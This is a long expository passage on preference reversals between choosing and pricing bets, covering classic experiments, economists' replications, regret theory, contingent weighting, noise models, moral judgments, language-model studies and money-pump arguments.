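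In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to eliminate carelessness. They tested 14 men one at a time, with a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each man made every choice three times and priced every bet three times. Before each third answer, which was binding, he was reminded of his earlier ones. Pricing followed the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method, under which a seller does best by stating the lowest price he would actually accept. Six of the men priced the $-bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet, and five more did so some of the time.

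### Gamblers in a casino

Students playing for small sums may not try very hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972; published as an article in 1973). A professional dealer ran the game, and the players bought chips with their own money. Forty-four people finished at least one game, which took one to four hours. Seven were local dealers, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. The stakes were still modest. Nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, though one player won $83.50 and another lost $82.75.

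The players took the P-bet in 229 pairs and priced the $-bet higher in 185 of them, or 81%. They took the $-bet in 255 pairs and priced the P-bet higher in only 25, or 10%.

The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, which Lichtenstein and Slovic made by swapping the wins and losses in the good bets. For example, one good $-bet had a two-in-twelve chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. The reversed bet had a two-in-twelve chance of losing 79 chips and otherwise won 5. A player who owned a bad bet could pay the dealer to take it away. If people base their prices mainly on payoffs, they should give the 79-chip loss too much weight and pay too much to be rid of the $-bet. As predicted, in 76% of the cases where players chose the bad $-bet over the bad P-bet, their prices implied that the $-bet was worse. The opposite reversal occurred in 20% of the cases where they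 chose the bad P-bet.

These bad bets rule out two other explanations of the original result. Players might have inflated their prices to bargain, or asked for high prices because they enjoyed playing and didn't want to sell. Either motive would have made them reluctant to pay the dealer, yet they offered too much to avoid playing the $-bets. The evidence is less complete than for the good bets, because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the bad pairs. In most of those, the player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other, and Lichtenstein and Slovic had made no prediction for that case.

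### The economists' attempt to discredit the finding

If people's ranking of two bets depends on how someone asks, then the preferences that economists infer from market behaviour may not exist in any stable form. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the psychologists' results showed this. Their paper *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". It listed thirteen possible explanations of the reversals, including that participants distrusted the experimenters for being psychologists. Because Grether and Plott were economists, they could address that explanation by running the study themselves.

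One of their pairs consisted of a bet with a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and a 1-in-36 chance of losing $1, and a bet with an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16 and a 25-in-36 chance of losing $1.50. The expected values are $3.86 and $3.85. They designed the experiment so that most ordinary economic explanations would predict few or no reversals.

The simplest explanation for the reversals was that people had too little incentive to think carefully. Grether and Plott paid one group a flat fee to answer hypothetical questions, while a second group could win or lose money depending on their answers. If carelessness caused the reversals, the second group should have made fewer of them.

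Income effects were another possible explanation. A person who has already won several bets is richer when she sets prices, and may be more willing to take risks than when she chose. Her choices and prices would then differ because her circumstances had changed. Grether and Plott told the second group that only one decision, drawn at random at the end, would count for money, so nobody became richer during the experiment. They also put some of the choices before the pricing task and some after it.

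It is unlikely that people had no preference between bets of nearly equal value and took the P-bet only because they had to choose. To test this explanation, Grether and Plott let participants answer that they didn't care which bet they got, and few did. Students in the 1971 data had already rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). They rated the P-bet choices that they later contradicted no lower than the others.

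Finally, people who hear the word "sell" may start to haggle out of habit, even under a pricing method that gives them no reason to. In another experiment, Grether and Plott asked some participants for the exact sum they would find as good as the bet, without mentioning a sale, and the reversals still occurred.

The incentives did not reduce the reversals either. Subjects priced the $-bet higher in 56% of P-bet choices without incentives and in 70% with them. They priced the P-bet higher in 11% and 13% of $-bet choices, respectively. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

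| Experiment | P-bet choices that prices contradicted | $-bet choices that prices contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, real money | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas, good bets | 81% | 10% |
| Grether and Plott, no incentives | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, real incentives | 70% | 13% |

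Grether and Plott tried to explain the finding away, but their experiments became the best-known evidence for it. One weakness in their controls was that the random draw, like the pricing method, gives people a reason to answer honestly only if they obey the cancellation rule. Even so, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe the pattern as easy to replicate and hard to eliminate in the many experiments that followed.

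### Why the asymmetry matters

As with framing effects, the direction of the contradictions helps to separate a systematic effect from ordinary wavering, so the second column of figures in the table is as important as the first. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what simple error would look like. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet, r the probability that she misreports her preference when choosing, and s the probability that she misreports it when pricing. She can then end up choosing the P-bet and pricing the $-bet higher in two ways: she prefers the P-bet and slips when pricing, or she prefers the $-bet and slips when choosing. The probability is

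p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The probability of the opposite reversal is

pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.

Subtracting one from the other leaves

(2p − 1)(s − r).

If the two bets are equally popular, or if people make mistakes equally often in both tasks, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, 42.5% of all pairs of answers combined a P-bet choice with a higher price for the $-bet, and 3.1% combined a $-bet choice with a higher price for the P-bet.

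Errors alone can still produce a lopsided result. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer the P-bet, and everyone chooses without error but makes errors 30% of the time when pricing. Then 24% will make the expected reversal and only 6% the opposite one. But 80% should also choose the P-bet, and in the experiment only 51% did. Lichtenstein and Slovic used all the figures together to solve for p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who truly prefer the P-bet. This product cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of p fits.

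The model assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rate. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, drop that assumption and require only that each person give the answer matching her true preference more than half the time in either task. This allows a much wider range of response patterns. For example, 20% of people might prefer the P-bet, always choose it, and price it higher only slightly more than half the time. The other 80% might prefer the $-bet and always price it higher, but choose it only slightly more than half the time. About half of all people would then choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher, and nobody would do the opposite. This is close to what Lichtenstein and Slovic found, even though nobody's preference changes between the tasks.

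This population is strange, though, because most of its members choose almost at random, yet their prices are perfectly consistent. People who choose almost at random don't usually report fairly strong preferences, as the students in 1971 did.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their tests to 323 earlier experiments, some with P-bets and $-bets and others that compared single choices with lists of choices. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of these experiments differed significantly from what stable but noisy preferences could produce. Such tests have little power, because they use only the share of people favouring the safer option in each task. The researchers then used richer data, in which the same people had made choices and stated values. Assuming that preferences and errors both follow a bell curve, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments.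 But people were more cautious when choosing in only about half the groups, and more cautious when valuing in the rest. The evidence that choices and valuations disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence that choosing generally makes people cautious.

### Moral judgments

Reversals also occur when no money is involved. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare two ways of killing one person to save others. In one, the killer acts directly and with gruesome violence, which is more repellent but saves 100 people. In the other, the killer acts through an intervening mechanism and saves five.

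Some people chose which of two actions was more morally right. Others did a matching task, in which one of the numbers of lives saved was missing and they filled it in so that the two actions were equally right. Someone who answers that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to match an indirect killing that saves five implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is more right than the indirect one. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), a conference poster by the same team, reports that people favoured the direct killing in 60% of the pairs when choosing, 92% when matching and 53% when rating each action on a scale.

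Those groups contained different people, but Landy and colleagues also tested 134 undergraduates in the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart. The students favoured the direct killing in 86% of pairs when matching and 53% when choosing or rating. Students who said they trusted their intuitions were somewhat more likely to reverse their preferences, with a correlation of 0.24.

A majority of answers favoured the direct killing in all these tasks, so individuals reversed their preferences but the group as a whole did not. The matching task is also biased toward approval. A person who thinks that no number of lives could justify the violence has no number she can honestly give, and any moderate number she writes will count as approval of killing to save 100. This bias could explain part of the gap, but it could not explain a preference reversal between two bets, since every bet in those experiments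 has some price that its owner would accept.

Landy and colleagues found a different kind of reversal when they varied how many actions a person saw. People who saw only one version of each dilemma rated the direct killing at 0.13 on average and the indirect killing at 1.32, with higher numbers meaning more right. People who saw both versions side by side rated them at 0.59 and 0.50. The change between conditions was statistically significant, but the side-by-side ratings were nearly tied. The procedures may also not be equivalent, because only people who see both actions can compare them.

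In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) extended the work to the funding of cancer treatments. One treatment saved more patients, and the other prevented more suffering. In two studies, people gave more weight to survival when matching than when choosing or rating. In a third, they gave it more weight when they saw the two treatments side by side than one after the other.

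Lemli and Landy argue that reversals in moral judgment are harder to excuse than reversals over goods. A shopper who prefers one product but prices another higher could say she was answering two different questions, about what she wants and what a thing is worth. This excuse is harder to make for someone who says a painful treatment is justified once it saves a certain number of patients, then judges it unjustified when it saves more, because both answers concern whether the treatment is right.

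### Language models

Large language models show a similar pattern. In 2026 a researcher posted the results of 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In some calls the model stated which of two bets it preferred, and in others it gave a selling price for one bet. The experiment covered 28 pairs of P-bets and $-bets and tested each model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

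Each call was separate, and the model had no memory of the others. No model therefore contradicted itself within a conversation, as the students and gamblers did. The researcher instead compared independent samples of answers. If c is the share of choices that go to the P-bet, and v is the probability that a sampled price for the P-bet is higher than one for the $-bet, the rate of inconsistency is

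c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

In the main version of the experiment, the contradiction rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. A model that answered every question at random would score 50%, so the direction of the contradictions is more informative than the rate. At the lowest settings, 38.9 of the 48.4 points came from choosing the P-bet and pricing the $-bet higher, and 9.5 came from the opposite. At the highest settings, the split was 25.4 to 5.3.

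The gap between c and v is the least disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce, like the minimum calculated for the disease problem. It averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. More reasoning removed much of the apparent inconsistency, but less of the part that random variation cannot explain. The models could compare bets, since they made few errors when one bet was plainly better. However, they may have learned to reverse preferences from the many published accounts of such reversals in their training data.

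Two ways of asking about preferences can also give conflicting answers for ordinary purchases. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for a second, and the tickets cost $350 and $280. The first flight is worth $50 more to the person than its price and the second $20 more, so the second would have to become $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. The models' direct answers often differed from the amount implied by their separate valuations. Ford and colleagues averaged over repeated calls, so random variation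 does not explain the difference. If one set of dollar values can represent the person's tastes, at least one of the two methods must give some wrong values.

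## Why prices and choices disagree

A preference reversal conflicts with the classical theory of choice, but it does not show which part has failed. A person's prices and choices are guaranteed to agree only if her preferences satisfy both transitivity and procedure invariance. When they disagree, either her preferences form a cycle or at least one of her prices isn't worth the same to her as the bet she priced.

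A person who chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other may have circular preferences. In that case, she may have answered every question truthfully, and the theory's assumption of transitivity is wrong. Alternatively, one of her prices may be wrong, in which case her answer depended on how the experimenter asked.

### Preferences that run in a circle

In 1982, David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory, which explains how truthful answers could produce a reversal. The theory assumes that people compare what an option gives them with what the rejected option would have given them, and that large differences count disproportionately more than small ones.

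As an illustration, suppose one roll of a die settles two bets, and a person can also have $7 for certain:

| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $18 | $0 | $0 |
| P-bet | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Sure sum | $7 | $7 | $7 |

If she scores each difference in payoff as its square, she chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, because the $-bet is ahead by $8 in the first column (64 points) and the P-bet by $10 in the second (100 points). She chooses the $-bet over the sure $7, because the bet is ahead by $11 once (121 points) and behind by $7 twice (98 points). But she chooses the $7 over the P-bet, because the bet is ahead by $3 twice (18 points) and behind by $7 once (49 points), so her preferences form a cycle.

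A sure $7.46 balances the $-bet, and a sure $5.86 balances the P-bet. If she states these as her prices, she will commit a preference reversal, although both prices are correct.

The three-way comparison with a sure sum is also the basis of a test. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, had people choose between the two bets, price each one, and choose between each bet and a sure sum X that the researchers had fixed in advance. They then examined the reversals in which X happened to fall between the two prices. Suppose someone prices the $-bet at $9 and the P-bet at $6, and X is $8. If her prices are right, she should take the $-bet over $8 and $8 over the P-bet. Her actual choices can follow any of four patterns:

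| $-bet or X? | P-bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of 620 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | X | Circular preferences | 10.0% |
| X | X | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| X | P-bet | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

In the first pattern, the prices agree with the choices, so the inconsistency must lie in the preferences themselves. In the second, the person priced the $-bet above $8 but then chose $8 over the bet. Regret theory predicts the first pattern, which accounted for only a tenth of cases. The $-bet was overpriced in 84% of cases.

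A second study replaced risk with delay. People chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and named the immediate cash sum they would accept for each. The payments, all hypothetical, ranged from $1,525 in six months to $3,550 in ten years. Reversals, in which people chose the earlier payment but set a higher price on the later one, were even more common than with bets. Of the 104 reversals the researchers could diagnose, 57 came from overpricing the later payment, 12 from underpricing the earlier one, 19 from both and 16 from circular preferences.

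### Whether the pricing method is to blame

Another line of defence accepts that the stated prices are wrong but attributes the error to the experiment. Under the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method, a seller in effect faces a two-stage gamble, first the random offer and then the bet itself if she keeps it. Stating her true price is best for her only if she treats two-stage gambles as expected utility theory requires.

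The reduction axiom requires a person to treat a gamble in stages as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. The independence axiom, a relative of the cancellation rule, requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same result in both cases. In the late 1980s, the economists Charles Holt, Edi Karni, Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal showed that people who violate one of these axioms could produce reversals in such experiments even if their preferences were transitive and stable. The method would give them a reason to ask for a price other than the gamble's cash equivalent.

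Tversky and colleagues designed a payment rule to exclude this possibility. In the sessions that paid real money, they drew one pair of bets at random. Each participant then had a 50% chance of playing the bet she had chosen from the pair and a 50% chance of playing the one she had priced higher. Loomes and Pogrebna call this an "ordinal payoff scheme", because the prices serve only to rank the bets. The seller has no random offer to take into account. A participant who prefers the P-bet can guarantee that she plays it by both choosing it and pricing it higher. She gains by contradicting herself only if she would rather have a coin toss decide which bet she plays.

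Reversals persisted, and Tversky and colleagues concluded that failures of independence and reduction could not adequately explain them. The results for delayed payments support this conclusion, since those options involve no gamble. The first experiment of 1971 also supports it, since students priced imaginary bets and received no randomly generated offers.

However, Loomes and Pogrebna point out that the scheme gives people no reason to state the right amounts. Someone who added $5 to both her prices would still rank the bets in the same order and lose nothing. But the diagnosis of overpricing depends on the amounts, because it compares each price with X.

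### Different weights for different questions

If most reversals come from prices that don't match choices, a theory has to explain why the mismatch favours the $-bet. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* proposes that the weight people give to each attribute of an option depends on the task. For a bet that offers a chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, a simple version of the model assigns these scores:

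in choice: log p + a log x

in pricing: log p + b log x

The numbers a and b measure how heavily the prize counts relative to the chance of winning it. A weight of 1 ranks bets by expected value, and a smaller weight favours bets with a high chance of winning. Procedure invariance requires a = b.

Take a P-bet with a 28-in-36 chance of $10 and a $-bet with a 3-in-36 chance of $100. The P-bet has the higher score in choice if

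log(28/36) + a log 10 > log(3/36) + a log 100.

In base 10, log 10 is 1 and log 100 is 2, so the condition becomes a < log(28/3), or a < 0.97. By the same arithmetic, the $-bet gets the higher price if b > 0.97. Anyone with a < 0.97 and b > 0.97 will therefore choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher.

The model also implies actual prices. A sure sum has a probability of 1, so its score in pricing is just b log c, and the sum c that ties with a bet is x × p^(1/b). Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 1.2:

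| | Value implied by choices | Stated price |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet | $7.30 | $8.11 |
| $-bet | $4.48 | $12.61 |

Giving more weight to the prize raises both prices. But the P-bet's price rises by only 11%, because its chance of winning is already high, while the $-bet's price almost triples.

The model is close to the classical theory because its choice score is the logarithm of p × x^a, an expected utility in which x dollars have a utility of x^a. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, observe that the model amounts to expected utility theory with a different degree of risk aversion in each task. It does not explain why the degree should change, so its defenders rely on two further ideas to explain this.

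### Compatibility and prominence

Scale compatibility is the idea that people give an attribute more weight when it is on the same scale as their answer. A bet's price and its prize are both in dollars, whereas the chance of winning is a fraction that people must convert into money. Anchoring, which Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1971, is one possible mechanism. A person pricing a bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the risk of not winning, but doesn't adjust far enough. The error is larger for the $-bet because its prize is further from what the bet is worth.

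If compatibility between prices and money prizes causes reversals, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) tested this in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* and found that the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The drop is large, but more than half of the reversals remained, so this compatibility is unlikely to be the only cause.

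Kim and colleagues tested for the change in weights by tracking where people looked. Their 24 participants each made 100 choices between bets and set 100 prices, and one decision counted for real money. The same bets appeared on the left of the screen in both tasks, so the researchers could compare how people examined them. People looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing, and they made the usual reversals. This fits contingent weighting well, but it does not establish that looking at the amounts made people weigh them more heavily, since people may look longest at what they have already decided to rely on.

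The other idea, the prominence effect, is that people tend to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they match them. Someone choosing between a safer car and a cheaper one can decide by telling herself that safety comes first. That principle doesn't help if she has to state what price would make the two cars equally good, because she then has to work out how much money the extra safety is worth.

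*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the contrast to other tasks. People in its experiments compared options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. They favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when choosing or judging how strongly they preferred one option than when matching options or stating their value in money. Ratings fell in between. The relevant difference therefore seems to be between questions that call for a qualitative judgment and questions that call for an amount.

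In the model, prominence lowers a and scale compatibility raises b. Either change alone can produce a reversal. A cautious person may regard the chance of winning as the most important feature of a bet, and prominence would then draw her towards the P-bet when she chooses. Kim and colleagues note that it is disputed whether the effect occurs with gambles. Prominence could still explain why some reversals remain when the prizes are not money.

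Scale compatibility and prominence also fit the moral judgments that Landy and colleagues collected. People who matched two killings by filling in a number of lives gave the number of lives more weight than people who chose between the killings, as scale compatibility predicts. Prominence predicts the same result if people regard the ban on violent killing as the more important consideration.

### Asking the same question many times

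The 1990 diagnosis rests on one answer to each question, but people don't always give the same answer twice, which can make their preferences look circular when they aren't. Loomes and Pogrebna illustrate the problem with 100 people whose preferences are not circular. They are equally likely to choose either of two bets, and for them both bets tie with the same sure sum.

If they are offered a somewhat larger sum, they still take the $-bet over the money 27% of the time, because their preferences about it are less precise, but they take the P-bet only 7% of the time. The probability that a person chooses the $-bet over the money, the money over the P-bet and the P-bet over the $-bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or 12.6%. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or 2.6%. Variability alone would therefore make the first cycle about five times as common as the second, so some of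 the 10% of cases that Tversky and colleagues attributed to circular preferences could be noise.

Loomes and Pogrebna dealt with this by repeating the questions. In their main experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick chose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They also chose four times between each bet and each of a range of sure sums. From these choices, the researchers estimated the sum that a person would be as likely to take as the bet. Participants also valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider. The instructions did not mention buying or selling, and payment followed the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method, which rewards accurate valuations.

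| | Values inferred from choices | Values stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| People making the usual reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People making the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |
| Average value of the $-bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the P-bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |

When the values came from choices, reversals almost disappeared, so circular preferences cannot be the main cause. An earlier experiment with 101 people and a different pair of bets similarly produced only ten reversals. Loomes helped devise regret theory, but his own data count against it as an explanation of reversals.

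Carelessness does not easily explain the direct valuations. Of the 117 people who made the usual reversal, 102 chose the P-bet on all eight occasions. For 85 of them, the median of the four values they gave the $-bet was above £12, which is more than the P-bet could pay.

Pricing and choosing also seem to involve different ways of thinking. The value that people's choices implied for the $-bet had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the value they stated for it, while the values they stated for two different $-bets had a correlation of 0.92. If people valued a bet by silently choosing between it and various sums, the first correlation should have been high too.

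These results agree with the 1990 diagnosis about circular preferences and the overpriced $-bet, but not about the P-bet. Tversky and colleagues found that people sometimes underpriced it, whereas Loomes and Pogrebna's participants valued it 8% more highly when they stated a value than when they chose. Contingent weighting predicts some overpricing of both bets, as in the worked example, but here it predicts too much for the P-bet. If we fit a and b (about 0.68 and 1.38) to the average values of the $-bet, the formula puts the stated value of the P-bet at £10.21, well above the actual £8.87. This is only a rough check because averages hide differences between people, but one pair of weights doesn't seem to fit both bets.

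### What the diagnosis could not detect

Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, traced the disagreement to how the 1990 test works, because it uses only cases in which X is above the price of the P-bet. To detect that someone overprices the P-bet, researchers would need to see her choose a sum below her price over the bet, but the test excludes those cases.

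In the worked example of contingent weighting, the person prices the P-bet at $8.11 and the $-bet at $12.61, but her choices imply values of $7.30 and $4.48, so she overprices both. If X is $9, she takes the $9 over either bet. The test then detects only the overpricing of the $-bet, because only that price is above $9.

Inflated prices can also hide circular preferences. The person in the regret example shows hers only when the sure sum is between $5.86 and $7.46. If she overprices both bets, a sum between her stated prices may be well above that range, and she will take the money over either bet. Li and Loomes add that the test discarded every reversal in which the sure sum, X, fell outside the two prices. This removed just under half of the reversals with bets and almost two-thirds of those with delayed payments.

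Their own experiment used the repeated-question method on a choice between £1,600 in eighteen months and £2,500 in five years. Of the 102 people whose values they could estimate, 70 chose the earlier payment at least three times out of four.

| | Values inferred from choices | Values stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| People making the usual reversal | 38 | 47 |
| People making the opposite reversal | 2 | 1 |
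| Average value of the later payment | £892 | £1,500 |
| Average value of the earlier payment | £879 | £1,245 |

People again overvalued both options when they stated values, especially the later payment. But this time most reversals remained when the values came from choices. Even when Li and Loomes treated differences of £25 or less as ties, 29 people still preferred the earlier payment in a direct choice but valued the later one more highly in their choices against cash. Circular preferences therefore seem to matter much more for delayed payments than the 1990 study suggested. The evidence comes from one pair of payments, and nobody received either.

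### Stable preferences and noisy answers

Researchers usually infer a violation of procedure invariance when the share of people who choose the safer option differs from the share who value it more highly. By that test, 56% of the 323 earlier experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalyzed show significantly more caution in choices than in valuations. But the two shares should match only if people are equally error-prone in both tasks, an assumption the reanalysis challenges.

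Suppose most people truly prefer a sure $20 to some bet. If they value the bet carefully but are less careful when choosing, 80% of the valuations might favour the $20 while only 65% of the choices do, because errors move the choices closer to an even split without any change in preference. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that, if preferences are stable, choices are much noisier than valuations.

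However, noise of this kind can explain only a limited gap between choosing and valuing. If each person's errors are equally likely to go either way, she favours the option she prefers at least half the time in both tasks. Her probability of favouring the P-bet can then differ between the tasks by at most 50 percentage points, and the same limit applies to the average over any group of such people. Only 3% of the earlier experiments exceed this limit by a statistically significant margin.

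Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment does exceed it. Of their 184 participants, 144 (78%) chose the P-bet more often than not, but only 25 (14%) gave it the higher median value, a gap of about 65 points. The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy showed in 2009 that expected utility with random errors could produce some lopsided reversals, but in his model the most extreme reversals are possible only for a range of bets that excludes these.

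In the richer data, where O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings, choices and valuations disagreed in different directions. When people compared a sure sum with a bet, they were usually more cautious in choosing if the bet had two possible outcomes, but more cautious in valuing if it had three. Comparisons between two bets with two outcomes each showed no consistent difference. These mixed results do not contradict the one-sided pattern in the classic experiments, because participants stated the amount that would make one option as good as another rather than pricing two bets separately. The valuations were also visibly lopsided, so some rejections may reflect a failure of the bell-curve assumption rather than unstable preferences.

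Errors in valuation may not be symmetrical. In 1986 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Michael Smith suggested that someone unsure what a bet is worth will name any price that isn't obviously wrong. Since a $-bet leaves far more room for overpricing than a P-bet, uncertainty would raise the $-bet's price much more.

In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) found strong evidence of lopsided errors. They had 252 people value pairs of bets in which both bets had the same expected value. In one pair, the riskier bet was a 2% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $3. In another, the riskier bet was an 18% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $27. People valued each bet in four ways. For example, they gave the prize that would make a 20% chance of winning as good as the bet, or the chance of winning $30 that would be as good as the bet. The table shows which bet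 most people's answers favoured.

| What people adjusted | Pairs with very different prizes | Pairs with similar prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Prize, at a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| Prize, at a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| Chance of winning $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| Chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

Scale compatibility predicts that people will favour the riskier bet when they answer in dollars and the safer bet when they answer in probabilities. This prediction holds in six of the eight cells. It fails for pairs with similar prizes in the first and third rows, where the ranking is reversed.

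Shubatt and Yang explain all eight by supposing that answers drift towards amounts that are hard to compare with the bet. A 2% chance of $30 is worth about as much as a 20% chance of $3. There is little room for error below $3 and plenty above it, so mistakes raise the average answer. An 18% chance of $30 is worth about as much as a 20% chance of $27. A 20% chance of $30 is plainly better than the bet, so nearly all the room for error is below $27, and mistakes lower the average answer.

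*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), the earlier paper that introduced this measure of difficulty, reports a direct test on preference reversals. The experiment first reproduced the usual reversals, then eliminated them by making the bets easier to compare with the prices. The same change eliminated reversals between earlier and later payments. Difficulty less obviously explains why reversals fall when prizes are not money, because a price in dollars is hardly easier to compare with a non-monetary prize than with a sum of money.

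Procedure invariance fails on both accounts, because people's answers depend systematically on the form of the question. Contingent weighting has usually been paired with the view that people construct their preferences, forming one when they choose and a different one when they price. On Shubatt and Yang's account, people can instead have a single stable preference and report it with errors that are predictable from the difficulty of the comparison.

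## Two arguments for invariance: sure losses and reflection

Wording effects and preference reversals show that people violate invariance, but not that they are wrong to do so. Defenders of invariance give two main arguments that violating it is a mistake. The first is that people who violate it can be led into a sure loss through trades they accept. The second is that people endorse invariance once they understand it, so those who violate it fail by their own standard.

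The sure-loss argument relies on a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to a person but together leave her with what she started with and less money. Philosophers first used money pumps to defend transitivity, according to Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014). Sarah Lichtenstein tried a version on a student who had reversed his preferences between two bets.

### How a student lost 149 points

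Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of a half-hour interview that Lichtenstein held with the student after an experiment. He had chosen between these bets three times and priced each of them three times:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | His prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 to win 1,600 points | 25 in 36 to lose 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 to win 400 points | 1 in 36 to lose 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

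The expected values are almost equal, at 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B every time and said he had no doubts about it.

Lichtenstein took the participant's latest prices, 550 for A and 400 for B, and asked him to imagine trading on them. He agreed that it would be reasonable to pay her 550 points for A. He then swapped A for B, the bet he preferred. She offered him 401 points for B, one more than his price, and he said he would "certainly" sell. This left him with no bet, as at the start, and 149 fewer points. Lichtenstein pointed out that she could repeat the trades indefinitely as long as he stuck to his answers.

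The same trades work on anyone who chooses B but prices A higher. Each round costs that person C(A) − C(B), less whatever the trader adds to make the offers attractive. The student was sure to lose even before the last trade, because he had paid 550 points for A and swapped it for B, which could pay at most 400.

The first trade assumes that the student would pay 550 points for A, but 550 was his selling price, and buying prices are usually lower. If he would pay only 390 points for A, Lichtenstein would take in 390 and pay out 401. To make a profit, she needs his buying price for A to be higher than his selling price for B.

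A similar money pump needs only two trades to work on a person whose preference changes with the wording. Suppose a shopper prefers ground beef to chicken when the beef is labelled "85% lean", but prefers the chicken when the beef is labelled "15% fat". In each case she would pay 50 cents to swap for the one she prefers. She starts with the chicken. A trader shows her the beef labelled "85% lean", and she pays 50 cents to swap. He then covers the label with one that reads "15% fat" and offers her the chicken back for another 50 cents. She accepts, and ends up with the same chicken and a dollar less.

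Her preferences under either label contain no cycles, so the loss comes entirely from the change of label. But the trader needs her to judge the beef by its latest label. If she remembers that it is 85% lean and works out that nothing has changed, she may refuse the second swap. She may also have good reason to swap back if she learns something about the beef from the new label.

People can end up worse off even without a trader, as when most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose a dominated pair of gambles. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend most framing effects, accept that two choices can each be unobjectionable but together be an error. They doubt that people outside the laboratory often face problems with amounts set so precisely to produce such an error.

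### What people do when they lose the money

Lichtenstein's trades were imaginary, but economists have since studied what happens when people lose real money through arbitrage, the practice of profiting from inconsistent prices. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) studied preference reversals and arbitrage together. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put participants whose choices conflicted with their prices through cycles of losing trades.

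People who lost money each time they reversed their preferences soon stopped doing so, and Chu and Chu found that the lesson carried over even to new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that it also carried over to hypothetical choices, where nobody could lose anything. Some of those choices involved gambles on experiences, such as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear.

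Cherry and colleagues observed that participants stopped reversing mostly by lowering the prices they stated, mainly for the $-bet, rather than by changing their choices. If overpricing of the $-bet causes most reversals, as the diagnostic experiments indicate, these participants were correcting the answer that was wrong. Their underlying preferences between the bets may never have changed.

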